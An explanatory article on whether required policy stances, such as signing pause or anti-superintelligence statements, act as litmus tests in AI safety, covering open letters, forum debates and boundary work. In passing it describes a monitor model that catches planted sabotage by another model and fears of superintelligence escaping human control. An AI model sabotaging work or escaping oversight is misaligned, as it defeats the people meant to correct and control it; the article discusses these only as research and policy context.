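# Political litmus tests in AI safety: how required policy positions affect what researchers study, say and believe

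## What is a political litmus test in a research field?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Technical work includes testing what AI models can do, tracing how they arrive at their outputs, and training them to refuse dangerous requests. Policy work concerns the rules that companies and governments should adopt. People disagree about what else the field includes. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count, including work on bias and privacy. They also document that people often speak as if only catastrophic risks from future systems counted. This narrower usage is common. Research on discrimination, surveillance and exploitation is mostly called AI ethics instead, and has largely separate authors and venues.

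Results in AI safety can bear directly on policy. If testers find that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, legislators have a reason to restrict the model. If someone finds a dependable way to supervise very capable models, the case for a pause (a temporary or conditional halt to the development of more capable AI) gets weaker. Neither finding settles what governments should do, since that also depends on how much risk people will accept and how rival countries would respond. Still, the same experts often give advice on both the research and the policy. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a political science term for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject, notions of validity and a policy project. It lists cohesion among the conditions under which such communities persuade governments.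 Members of such a field therefore have a legitimate reason to want their colleagues to agree in public.

### The three parts of a test

In American politics, a litmus test is a single question, often about abortion, that a president or senator uses to decide whether to back a judicial candidate. The phrase comes from chemistry, where litmus paper turns red in acid but doesn't measure exactly how strong the acid is. Defenders of the practice hold that some issues matter enough to override everything else about a candidate. The test sometimes fails to predict how a judge will rule. Earl Warren, for example, was known as a conservative when he joined the Supreme Court, but he led it as a liberal.

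Carried over to a research field, a political litmus test has three parts:

- a stance on a policy that other people can see;
- gatekeepers, meaning people who control something a researcher needs, such as jobs, grants, invitations or trust;
- a penalty or reward that the gatekeepers attach to the stance, whatever the quality of the researcher's work.

AI researchers have signed many public letters, which make a stance easy to see because a name is either on the list or not. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) describes a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides, and a signature shows little about which of them a person agrees with.

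Refusing to work with someone because of their conduct is different from refusing because of their opinions. Belfield recounts that in 2018 fifty researchers refused all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean institute, over a suspected autonomous weapons project with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would do no such work. The researchers' refusal did not depend on the quality of KAIST's research, but they were reacting to what they thought it was building.

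People can act as gatekeepers without holding an official post. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, use the term "soft censorship" for ostracism, public shaming and double standards in hiring or funding that keep research from reaching an audience. They distinguish censorship, which targets ideas, from discrimination, which targets people. A litmus test screens people, but excluding them can also exclude their ideas.

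In the sociology of science, the norm that such a test breaks is called universalism. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, wrote that under this norm scientists judge claims by "preestablished impersonal criteria", and that restricting careers "on grounds other than lack of competence" holds back knowledge. He also observed that people who break the norm seldom reject it openly. They may exclude a scientist as an enemy of the state or the church, and so avoid any argument about the science. In a later assessment, *The “Normative Structure” of Social Science*, Hillmert concludes that scholars now recognise Merton's principles more widely but do not fully practise them.

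A test can favour either side of a policy question. A grant-maker might prefer applicants who support a pause, while a manager at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable AI models) might pass over the same people. In 2025, campaigners gathered names for a statement against superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks). One of them, Tegmark, wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that company staff who feared "blowback" could promise to sign once a chosen number of colleagues had done so. The offer is testimony about a feared penalty, and such fear could keep names off the list even if no company had punished anyone.

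### Four things that resemble a test

Suppose a researcher builds a monitor, an AI model that reads another model's work and flags attempts at sabotage. In her trials, it catches nine out of ten planted attempts. She also opposes a pause in AI development because she thinks safety researchers learn most from the newest models and would be left experimenting on old ones.

A researcher applies for a grant to extend her work. The committee ranks her proposal near the top, but rejects it after a member mentions an article in which she argued against a pause in AI development. It would have funded the same proposal from a supporter of a pause. A decision like this involves a political litmus test because a different stance would have changed the outcome for the same work. The test can also favour a researcher, as when a committee funds a weaker proposal because its author signed a letter the committee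 agrees with.

Suppose instead that the committee turns her down because the planted sabotage was crude and a capable model would try something subtler. The committee is then applying a standard of evidence, which she can meet by running harder trials, without changing her opinions. In one real case, the AI company Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR could have made the same objection to a company with any view on a pause.

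Standards can still hide a litmus test if reviewers apply them unevenly. Clark and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologist Stephen Ceci and others, who sent research proposals to university ethics boards. The boards more often rejected proposals to study discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. They justified the rejections with respectable reasons, such as small samples, but did not apply the same standards to the other proposals. The monitor case could involve a similar hidden test if the committee did not also require subtle sabotage in proposals from applicants whose politics it liked.

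A field can also legitimately exclude people who don't share its purpose. One devoted to preventing harm from AI need not fund someone who is indifferent to harm. By the definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour, the monitor clearly belongs in the field because it aims to reduce harm, and the researcher's objection to a pause is an opinion about means. A group that exists to campaign for a pause could still refuse to hire her as a spokesperson, because supporting a pause is part of that job. The case is harder when a colleague believes that only a pause can prevent catastrophe, because to that colleague, opposing one looks like working against the field's purpose. Much of the dispute over tests is about whether it does, and the answer depends on how strong the evidence is that other means will fail.

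Harding and Kirk-Giannini also distinguish between the concept people think they apply and the one that governs their decisions. They use this distinction to discuss the neglect of work on bias and privacy. By analogy, a funder might sincerely describe its purpose as reducing harm but in practice look for support for a pause in AI development.

A conflict-of-interest rule concerns what a person stands to gain. If the researcher owns shares in a frontier lab, a panel can require her to disclose them or bar her from judging that lab's models. The rule must also apply to a supporter of a pause who owns the same shares, and it should cover a campaigner whose salary depends on donations to the cause. It becomes a litmus test if the panel checks only one side's finances. Employment at a frontier lab is hard to classify because a salary is an interest and many people also see the choice of employer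 as a stance.

In an ordinary disagreement, a colleague may publish a harsh reply to her case against a pause, call it reckless, and still cite the monitor and invite her to workshops. She may lose the argument, but she faces no professional penalty. This is harder to distinguish from a litmus test when the harsh colleagues also decide who gets hired, because she may reasonably expect a penalty that none of them has threatened and change what she says to avoid it.

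### Four channels into the field's work

If gatekeepers apply a political litmus test, it can change what people in the field say, who joins, what gets funded, and which criticism gets considered.

What researchers say changes fastest. People with the disfavoured stance can keep quiet or profess the favoured one, and everyone else then misjudges how much agreement there is. At a social psychology conference in 2011, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked the conservatives in an audience of more than 1,000 to raise their hands, and three did. *Political diversity in social and personality psychology* (Inbar and Lammers, 2012) reported a later survey of members of the society that held the conference, in which 6% of respondents called themselves conservative overall. The same share of Haidt's audience would have been about sixty people, but the two groups were not identical, so the gap is only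 a rough guide to how many conservatives kept quiet.

A litmus test works more slowly through recruitment. Some people who would fail it never apply, others leave, and the remaining members resemble one another more each year. This matters for correcting errors as well as fairness. Clark and colleagues point out that rivalry between scientists can offset their individual biases, but only if the rivals want different things to be true.

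Funding shapes the research agenda, the set of questions a field treats as worth money and time. Someone who doubts the value of an AI pause is more likely to propose a study of its downsides, while a supporter is more likely to propose one on how to enforce it. A funder who screens out either person may also lose the study, without having decided against the topic.

A test also lets people discount criticism because of the critic's policy position. If the researcher with the monitor finds an error in a well-known argument for a pause, her colleagues can attribute her objection to her politics and leave the error uncorrected. The effect extends outside the field because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini note, the field's boundaries help determine which researchers count as experts and take part in public and political discussion.

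Clark and colleagues describe how such losses could add up to a false consensus. In an invented example, ten equally good studies test whether a safety method works. Four find that it does and six find that it does not. If four of the six unwelcome studies go unpublished, readers see four studies in favour and two against, and conclude the opposite of what the full evidence supports. This can happen even if every published study is sound and everyone reads the evidence without bias, although motivated reasoning, the habit of weighing evidence towards a conclusion one wants, would make it worse.

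### Why the effects are hard to measure

Nobody can count the proposals that researchers decided not to write, so surveys ask researchers whether they censor themselves, and the answers depend heavily on the question. In one national survey of American faculty that Clark and colleagues cite, 91% said they were at least somewhat likely to censor themselves in publications, meetings, presentations or on social media, but only 25% said they were "very" or "extremely" likely to do so in academic publications. The larger figure surely includes some ordinary tact. A separate survey of 468 American psychology professors is more telling, because those who believed a taboo conclusion was true censored themselves more than those who did not, which means that open discussion underrepresents their view.

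The second difficulty is self-selection. A field may lean one way because gatekeepers turn away people with other views, or because the work appeals to people of one outlook. Two studies of American academic life seem to support opposing explanations.

Inbar and Lammers asked social and personality psychologists whether they would discriminate against conservatives. Of the 292 participants, 37.5% of those answering said they would be at least somewhat inclined to prefer the more liberal of two equally qualified job candidates, and 14.0% said they would be reluctant to invite a conservative colleague to a symposium. A conservative perspective would count against a grant application for 23.8% and against a paper for 18.6%. The hiring question fits the definition of a litmus test well because it holds qualifications equal. The questions about grants and papers fit less well, since a reviewer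 might object to any political slant in research, although Inbar and Lammers found that more liberal respondents objected more. About 15% of the people invited took part, and they reported inclinations, not decisions. Inbar and Lammers think the figures are, if anything, too low, because few psychologists like to admit to discrimination.

The sociologist Neil Gross and two colleagues observed behaviour instead. As Inside Higher Ed reported, they posed as students and emailed the directors of leading doctoral programmes in five subjects. Some emails mentioned work on Barack Obama's presidential campaign, some mentioned John McCain's, and some left politics out. Independent raters compared the replies for speed, information and warmth, and the team found no significant evidence of bias. In a companion study that followed young Americans over several years, 49% of those seeking doctorates were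 liberal, compared with 35% of the whole group. Gross considered the two studies together to be strong evidence for self-selection.

Both sets of results can be true. A director can send a polite reply without giving anything up, whereas giving one candidate a job means denying it to another, and Gross's team acknowledged that bias might appear later, at admission. Peter Wood, the president of the National Association of Scholars, a group critical of liberal bias in universities, raised a deeper objection: conservatives may stay away because they can see how they would be treated. Gross answered that an "unwelcoming" profession is still a case of self-selection rather than exclusion. Wood's argument is the stronger one for detecting a litmus test. A well-known test would produce few rejections, because the people likely to fail it would not apply.

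The third difficulty is that researchers may share a stance because the evidence supports it. If most people who study AI risk closely come to support a pause because the arguments are good, the field will look uniform without any test. Opponents might also receive fewer grants because their work is worse. Inbar and Lammers concede a version of this point when they say that geologists need not welcome a colleague who thinks the earth is flat, but they answer that many political beliefs are neither true nor false. A view on a pause combines a forecast with a judgement about acceptable risk, and their answer applies only to the judgement.

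A good test would therefore hold the work constant. Clark and colleagues propose sending journals manuscripts with identical methods but different results, to see whether reviewers criticise the methods more harshly when they dislike the findings. A version for AI safety would vary the author instead. Reviewers would score the same monitoring proposal, with one line of the biography changed at random to show that the applicant has signed a call for a pause, argued against one, or said nothing in public. Including applicants who have said nothing would separate a penalty for one side from a reward for the other. In a small field, reviewers may realise that an applicant is invented, so the study might have to use openly hypothetical cases, which would bring back the problem of people giving the answer that sounds best.

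Weaker kinds of evidence are easier to collect. Anonymous surveys can compare what people believe with what they think their colleagues believe. Funders can let outside researchers study their records of rejected applications. A long-term study can follow people from before they enter the field, including those who decide not to enter. Personal accounts can show that a penalty occurred at least once, if someone can check the quality of the work involved, but not how often penalties occur. Most of the direct evidence on litmus tests in AI safety comes from personal accounts, while most of the measurements come from other fields and apply to AI safety by analogy.

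## Which policy positions have been used as tests in AI safety?

Since March 2023, five open statements and a Californian bill have given people worried about AI six prominent chances to take a public position or decline to. An organiser openly used one of them, the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, to sort the field by presenting it as a way to tell two camps apart. There is little sign that gatekeepers punished anyone for declining to take a position on the other five.

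### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark chairs, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk.

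People who declined to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause gave incompatible reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop it, wrote in Time magazine that he did not sign because the letter asked for too little. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, complained that it lacked technical detail about what to pause. Several AI ethics researchers thought it drew attention away from present dangers and toward imagined ones. Whether someone signed was therefore a poor measure of their concern about AI. The public arguments were fierce, but no well-documented case has emerged of a safety researcher losing a job, a grant or an invitation over the letter.

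In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. As Max Tegmark later pointed out, people who opposed the race between those companies also signed. Signing did not commit anyone to a policy, so an executive could take the statement as a reason to build powerful AI carefully before someone careless did, and a critic could take it as a reason to prevent anyone from building it.

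Some prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, then at Meta, rejected the statement's premise, so it did separate people who feared extinction from people who did not. They disagreed about how likely the danger was. A funder or employer could have learned almost nothing from the list of names about differences among people who shared the fear.

### California's SB 1047

People have to be more specific when they take a position on a bill. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them if a model caused catastrophic harm. Bengio and Musk supported the bill, and a sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. Google, Meta and OpenAI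 opposed it, and OpenAI argued that Washington should regulate the most advanced AI. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared that it would hurt universities and open-source developers. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter in favour of SB 1047, some of them against their own employer's position. They would be the likely targets if companies punished staff for policy views. In a comment under Tegmark's 2025 post, an OpenAI employee suggested that nervous colleagues ask people who had signed the SB 1047 petition whether they had felt any pushback, and wrote that, as far as he knew, none had. He is very probably the computer scientist Boaz Barak, since other commenters addressed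 him as Boaz. His invitation to check the claim makes it more credible, but he was describing only one company and might not have known if a manager had quietly withheld a promotion.

### The superintelligence statement and Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement that demanded more. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely, and strong public support for building it. Bengio signed again. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

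Tegmark then published *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety argue about strategy. He wrote that people who considered themselves members of the community had increasingly split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". By his account, its members think superintelligence is inevitable because of competition between companies, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B wants nobody to race, because superintelligence might escape control, entrench a tyranny, leave people powerless or wipe them out.

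Both camps had been able to support the extinction statement, but Tegmark wrote that the 2025 statement "conveniently separates the two groups". As evidence, he said he had personally invited the chief executives of all the American frontier labs to sign it, and none had. He also wrote that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those of the Food and Drug Administration, which keeps a medicine off the market until independent experts have judged it safe. He said most people he met, including senior decision-makers, did not know about this division and asked only whether he was for or against AI. A key goal of the statement, he wrote, was to make the division visible.

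This gives anyone who wants to screen people by their views a visible stance to check and a reason to care about it. Tegmark did not ask anyone to withhold money or work from Camp A, and he conceded that a person's employer does not determine their camp. An employee of a leading company had told Tegmark that he would sign if he did not fear the effect on his career. Barak answered that no one at OpenAI should feel intimidated and that he did not expect signatories there to suffer for signing. Other commenters replied that he could not speak for future managers or employers, and he agreed that nobody could give an absolute guarantee.

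A missing signature is also weak evidence of membership in Camp A. Barak refused to sign because he found the statement vague and hard to put into practice. He noted that there was no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of what would count as working on it rather than on AI in general, and he predicted that a prohibition would drive companies or countries to develop it in secret. He also wrote that AI needs thoughtful regulation, the view that Tegmark associated with Camp B. Another commenter had signed the extinction statement and would happily have signed the new one if it had stopped at the condition about safety. He objected to the requirement of public support. After decades of living with California's referendums, he distrusted popular votes on critical decisions, and he listed the smallpox vaccine and seatbelt laws among good things that the public had once opposed.

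Tegmark answered the charge of vagueness by arguing that legislators often settle the exact wording of a ban after there is broad agreement that one is needed, and that the statement was meant to create that agreement. One of his supporters added that the statement did not presuppose a law. In the 1970s, biologists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA through consensus and moral pressure alone. These are reasonable defences of a campaign document, but they do not make it more useful for classifying people. The looser the wording, the harder it is to know whether someone who declined to sign rejected the goal or only the wording.

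### The objection that naming camps hardens them

Raemon, a LessWrong user, thought that Tegmark had found a real division and that people should keep track of it, but worried that a post with that title would turn the division into two groups. According to a later reply, it would be fine to tell people that they have an important disagreement about racing, but asking "which side are you on?" encourages them to defend an identity. Other critics feared that if a stranger assigned someone to Camp A, that person would hold on to a view that an argument might have changed. One member of PauseAI, a campaign for a halt, could imagine a version of himself who judged the trade-offs differently and worked at Anthropic. He wanted to cooperate with that person rather than be in a separate camp.

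*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, another post on the forum, raises the further worry that hostility around AI could feed conflict, which could itself end in catastrophe. Its author acknowledges that it is hard to judge how much enmity any one remark creates, or whether the benefits of open discussion outweigh it.

In one small case, the camp label was used as a mark against people. Someone shared Tegmark's post on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. The poster no longer identified with the movement, having concluded that most of it was in Camp A. A reader replied with a poll of 39 forum users, in which 13% wanted nobody ever to build AI that matches human abilities across the board, 26% wanted some form of pause at once, and 21% wanted one if a particular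 event or threshold arrived. Only 5% wanted to speed up AI in a safe American lab. The poster welcomed the result but answered that the poll did not include the movement's large donors and main organisations, and that investments in Anthropic had corrupted them. Thirty-nine volunteers cannot show what a movement thinks, but the exchange does show how a label can be applied without enough evidence, since the poster had attached it to thousands of people before anyone had asked them.

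A similar poll on LessWrong, with about 30 voters, found the most support for a pause that every country joined and almost none for a unilateral one. Its author warned of selection bias. The results are limited evidence, but they suggest a range of opinions about conditions and timing that a division into two camps doesn't capture well.

### A third position, and whether anyone holds it

The most substantial challenge to the scheme came from people who wanted to pursue both global coordination and safety work. One complained that Tegmark had misunderstood their position, which was that the world should try hard to coordinate while also funding safety work that would help if coordination failed, and that a relatively responsible developer should not stop on its own. Another proposed a Group C for people who are deeply unsure whether anyone can stop the race or make superintelligence safe during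 it, and who therefore try to get both efforts enough resources. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post replying to Tegmark, called his framing counterproductive, and a commenter recommended it as a statement of much the same view.

One critic called Group C fake and thought public positions on AI risk were so often insincere that it made little sense to take them at face value. He argued that camps direct funding, hiring and attention more or less as units, so the way to tell what a person believes is to watch what they do when power is at stake, such as when they allocate grants or advise on hiring. He guessed that almost nobody currently deserved to be treated as a genuine member of Group C "for purposes of allocating funding to them".

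This is the closest thing in the discussion to a political litmus test, because it ties a person's funding to a judgement about which camp they belong to. It is also stricter than Tegmark's version, since stating the right opinion would not be enough. The commenter admitted he might be wrong, and nothing indicates that a funder acted on his advice.

The critic's opponents gave counterexamples. One wrote that he had spent time and money promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for stopping, and that he also did technical safety research, usually on the assumption that the race would continue. He asked whether he was a fake member. The critic was a little more inclined to believe him but wanted more evidence. Another opponent pointed to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, whose grants had supported both technical research and efforts that might lead to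 international agreements. The counterexamples are convincing, at least against the claim that practically nobody holds the third position. Somebody who funds both approaches behaves exactly as a sincere member of Group C would, and demanding further proof of sincerity makes the accusation impossible to refute.

### The case for separate labels

Defenders of the division appealed to the stakes. One wrote that he disliked polarisation but also disliked the prospect of everyone he loved being killed. He argued that people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who want to build it have incompatible aims, and that a shared name hides this. He thought the statement was useful because it broke up an alliance that existed only through confusion. He did not consider Camp A's members immoral for their opinion, but he thought that shaming people is sometimes necessary, and that the norms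 that make a forum good at finding the truth may differ from those most likely to keep families alive.

He has a point about the label. If a legislator hears that "the AI safety community" supports a company's plan, it matters whether half of that community thinks the plan will be fatal. But the argument for shaming depends on a premise that the other side disputes. A self-described member of Camp A replied that advocates of a ban had no workable plan for enforcing one while Russia was at war in Europe and China threatened Taiwan. He also doubted that humanity would get only one attempt at superintelligence, since developers could learn from the systems that came just before it. Shaming him for these objections makes it harder to find out whether they are right.

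Some members of Camp B want superintelligence never to exist, while others would accept it once it is proven safe. Several commenters saw no reason to argue about this yet, because both sides want to stop the race now. Their reasoning is sound for a coalition, and it applies equally to Group C, which also wants to stop the race.

### The dispute over climate policy

Critics of the post repeatedly cited climate change as a warning. One argued that the issue had become a matter of identity in the United States, so Americans came to doubt human-caused warming more even as the evidence for it grew. He thought advocates of caution about AI had strong arguments but were few in number, so they would do well in a discussion but badly in a fight.

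Another commenter called the comparison poor. He did not find it obvious that polarisation has held back action on climate change, or that it would hold back AI safety in the same way. He wrote that most countries treat climate change as a matter of cross-party agreement, and that practical problems of implementation had limited results more than polarisation had. He also thought that explaining a worldwide problem by American party politics fit poorly with the idea that AI safety is an international movement. TsviBT raised the opposite danger. Treating Camp A's stance as one respectable view among many reminded him of describing the statisticians who disputed the link between smoking and cancer as people with a nuanced view.

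According to a further reply, meant to reconcile the two sides, polarisation over climate change did limited damage because the problem proved easier to solve than people had feared, without much help from governments. On this view, polarisation would matter far more for AI if making it safe turns out to be hard and to need large government support.

The participants were partly arguing about different things, since one side was describing how polarisation affects beliefs and the other how it affects policy. Polarisation could badly distort beliefs in one country while world emissions depended mainly on other things. Neither side offered measurements of policy results with and without polarisation, so the comparison in the thread remained a contested analogy.

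### The employees' letter of July 2026

The next document, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from inside the companies. It starts from the labs' belief that they may be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Society may need more time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

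Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. Amodei signed it, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google's head of AI safety, and the number of signatories later reached 1,171. Stan stressed that the letter asks only to make sure that the option to pause or slow down exists, not for anyone to do so now. But a day later, ABC13 Houston's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff wanted the government to slow AI development. A gatekeeper who relied on that headline would have misjudged what the signatories had endorsed.

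The signatories' personal comments also differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race and wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote only of a "possible need" for coordination. Christian Ryan of Anthropic valued a US-backed effort as a protection for the free world.

The letter was for employees of frontier AI companies, so we can't infer anything about most of the field from who didn't sign. A missing signature might mean something within the companies, but there is no publicly known case of a manager holding one against someone. The social pressure had plausibly changed direction by 2026. In 2025 an employee feared that signing a statement would harm his career, whereas employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who signed in 2026 were agreeing with their employer.

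Barak signed too. When he refused in 2025, he said he objected to an ill-defined prohibition, and the new letter did not contain one. His signature would be harder to explain if he had refused because he wanted to race.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. They say Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and ask the public to reject its attempt to amass power. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the Center for AI Safety led the effort and that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

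The signatories want very different things. They include Tegmark, the founders of PauseAI and the leaders of ControlAI, another group that campaigns against superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, as did Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the open-source company Hugging Face. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, as saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything".

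For that reason the statement cannot work as a litmus test of policy positions. A signature is compatible with wanting to stop AI and with wanting to accelerate it. What the signatories share is a verdict on one company's conduct, and the Center for AI Safety supported that verdict with three specific charges, which Constantin summarised:

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
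- In February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it had set for itself on handling dangerous models, by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Readers can check claims like these, which makes the claims closer to criticism of a safety report than to a question about which side someone is on. The statement could still become a litmus test if employers or funders began to treat a missing signature, or a job at Anthropic, as disloyalty to the cause, even though its text does not require that use. People already disagree about whether safety researchers should quit frontier labs.

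Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes an essay by Amodei, published on 30 November, that bears on the charge that Anthropic is building what it warns about. Amodei calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

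The case for dropping the unilateral commitments is that a developer that holds back alone falls behind its rivals and does little to reduce overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* set out this reasoning and answered that it creates a vicious cycle, since looser commitments speed up development and faster development is then a reason to loosen them again. Both points can be true, because one company's pause may achieve little, and an industry in which every company reasons this way will still go faster. The employees' letter describes the same problem, and its signatories wanted governments to solve it.

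On lobbying, Anthropic can point to its own proposals for regulation, but their merits are disputed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) examined a leaked bill the company had drafted. He found it stronger than a rival proposal in some respects and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He concluded more broadly that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. The statement's blunt wording doesn't allow for the possibility that a company is the best available option.

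Anthropic has also warned investors about possible trouble from the opposite direction. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company listed "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" among the possible consequences of its stance on safety. The warning shows that Anthropic's leaders think a government might apply its own test, which a company would fail by worrying too much about AI. It is not evidence that Anthropic has been penalized, because a company has legal reasons to list every conceivable risk.

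### How the question changed between 2023 and 2026

The March 2023 letter divided people over whether to slow AI development at all, and no head of a leading lab would stop training. By September 2026, several were asking for a slowdown themselves. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) connects the surge in public attention with researcher Jacob Coxon's announcement on 9 September that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. The chief executives' calls for a slowdown followed within days. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* noted how sudden the change was, and that China called it a "Cold War tactic".

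The vocabulary became less reliable as more people adopted it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had called for a coordinated industry pause earlier in 2026. In November Amodei rejected pausing but titled his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legally required risk assessments and outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies let a much stronger model help build the next one.

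These proposals fit neither of Tegmark's camps. Amodei wants binding rules, which Tegmark had associated with Camp B, but also wants his company to keep building, which puts him in Camp A. He may have changed his mind, or he may have found a form of slowdown that does little harm to his company, and his support for rules in general doesn't show which.

Lifland, whose organisation forecasts the development of AI, commended Amodei for publishing his views but disagreed with some of them. Amodei seemed to think that domestic measures could make the risk very small. Lifland and his colleagues think that making it that small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. They would therefore negotiate with China and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show that the United States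 is serious. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This is a detailed version of the third position that a critic had called fake a year earlier.

The disagreements at the end of 2026 are about when to slow AI down, for how long, and whether to wait for other countries. A funder who still asked only the 2023 question, whether an applicant wanted to slow AI down, would get the same answer from Lifland and Amodei.

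## How does the field decide who belongs and whose criticism counts?

A funder who learns little from asking applicants about a slowdown can still ask whether their work is really AI safety. Sociologists call the arguments and practices by which people settle such questions boundary work. Gieryn (1983) set out the idea in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. He studied how scientists described science when authority, jobs or money depended on the description, whereas philosophers had long looked for a feature that all sciences share and nothing else has. He found that scientists' descriptions changed depending on which rival they were comparing science with. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, for example, presented science as practical and based on observed facts when he compared it with religion, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he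 compared it with engineering.

Gieryn identified three goals that boundary work can serve:

- expansion, in which members of one profession claim ground that another holds and stress the contrasts that flatter them;
- expulsion, in which they treat rivals inside the field as outsiders, with labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur";
- protection of autonomy, in which they keep outsiders from controlling their work, often by blaming someone else for its harmful consequences.

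He did not think people who do this are acting in bad faith. Science is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall emphasized whichever helped his case.

### Phrenology in Edinburgh

Gieryn's example of expulsion is the campaign against phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists believed that separate organs in the brain produced separate traits, and that they could read a person's character from bumps on the skull. Much of the public regarded George Combe, the city's most vocal advocate of phrenology, as a genuine scientist, but the anatomists at the medical school did not.

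Some objections concerned evidence. Combe held that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. William Hamilton, a philosopher, ran experiments and found the opposite. Combe answered that Hamilton's measurements were irrelevant because phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Other objections concerned Combe himself. Anatomists argued that his religious and political ambitions had corrupted his judgement, and Hamilton challenged him to produce one practising anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology. Combe replied that the experts could not judge him fairly because most had already expressed contempt.

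Combe failed to get a chair at the university, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science did not let him form a phrenological section. Physiologists later adopted some phrenological ideas without admitting him to their field.

He was wrong about skulls, and Hamilton's experiments were a good reason to reject his theory, but his complaint about the judges was reasonable. A field can reach the right verdict partly by unfair means, so evidence of boundary work does not show that the people it excluded were right. To find that out, someone has to check whether the insiders answered the argument, as Hamilton did with his measurements, or only attacked the person making it.

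### Boundary work in AI safety

*Whose Safety?*, a 2026 paper by Silva and Serena Oduro, quotes two interviews from 2023 that fit Gieryn's description of expansion. Rolling Stone asked Geoffrey Hinton about the risks of language models that Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, had described in the paper that led to her losing her job at Google. Hinton answered that he considered bias and discrimination a less serious threat than digital intelligence replacing humans. When the news programme Democracy Now! asked Max Tegmark about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Both men may have ranked the dangers correctly, but their answers also moved the conversation away from Gebru's area of expertise and towards their own.

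The clearest attempt at expulsion came in the argument over Tegmark's two camps, when a LessWrong commenter called the third position fake. The word was a way to exclude people, as "pseudo" had been in Edinburgh.

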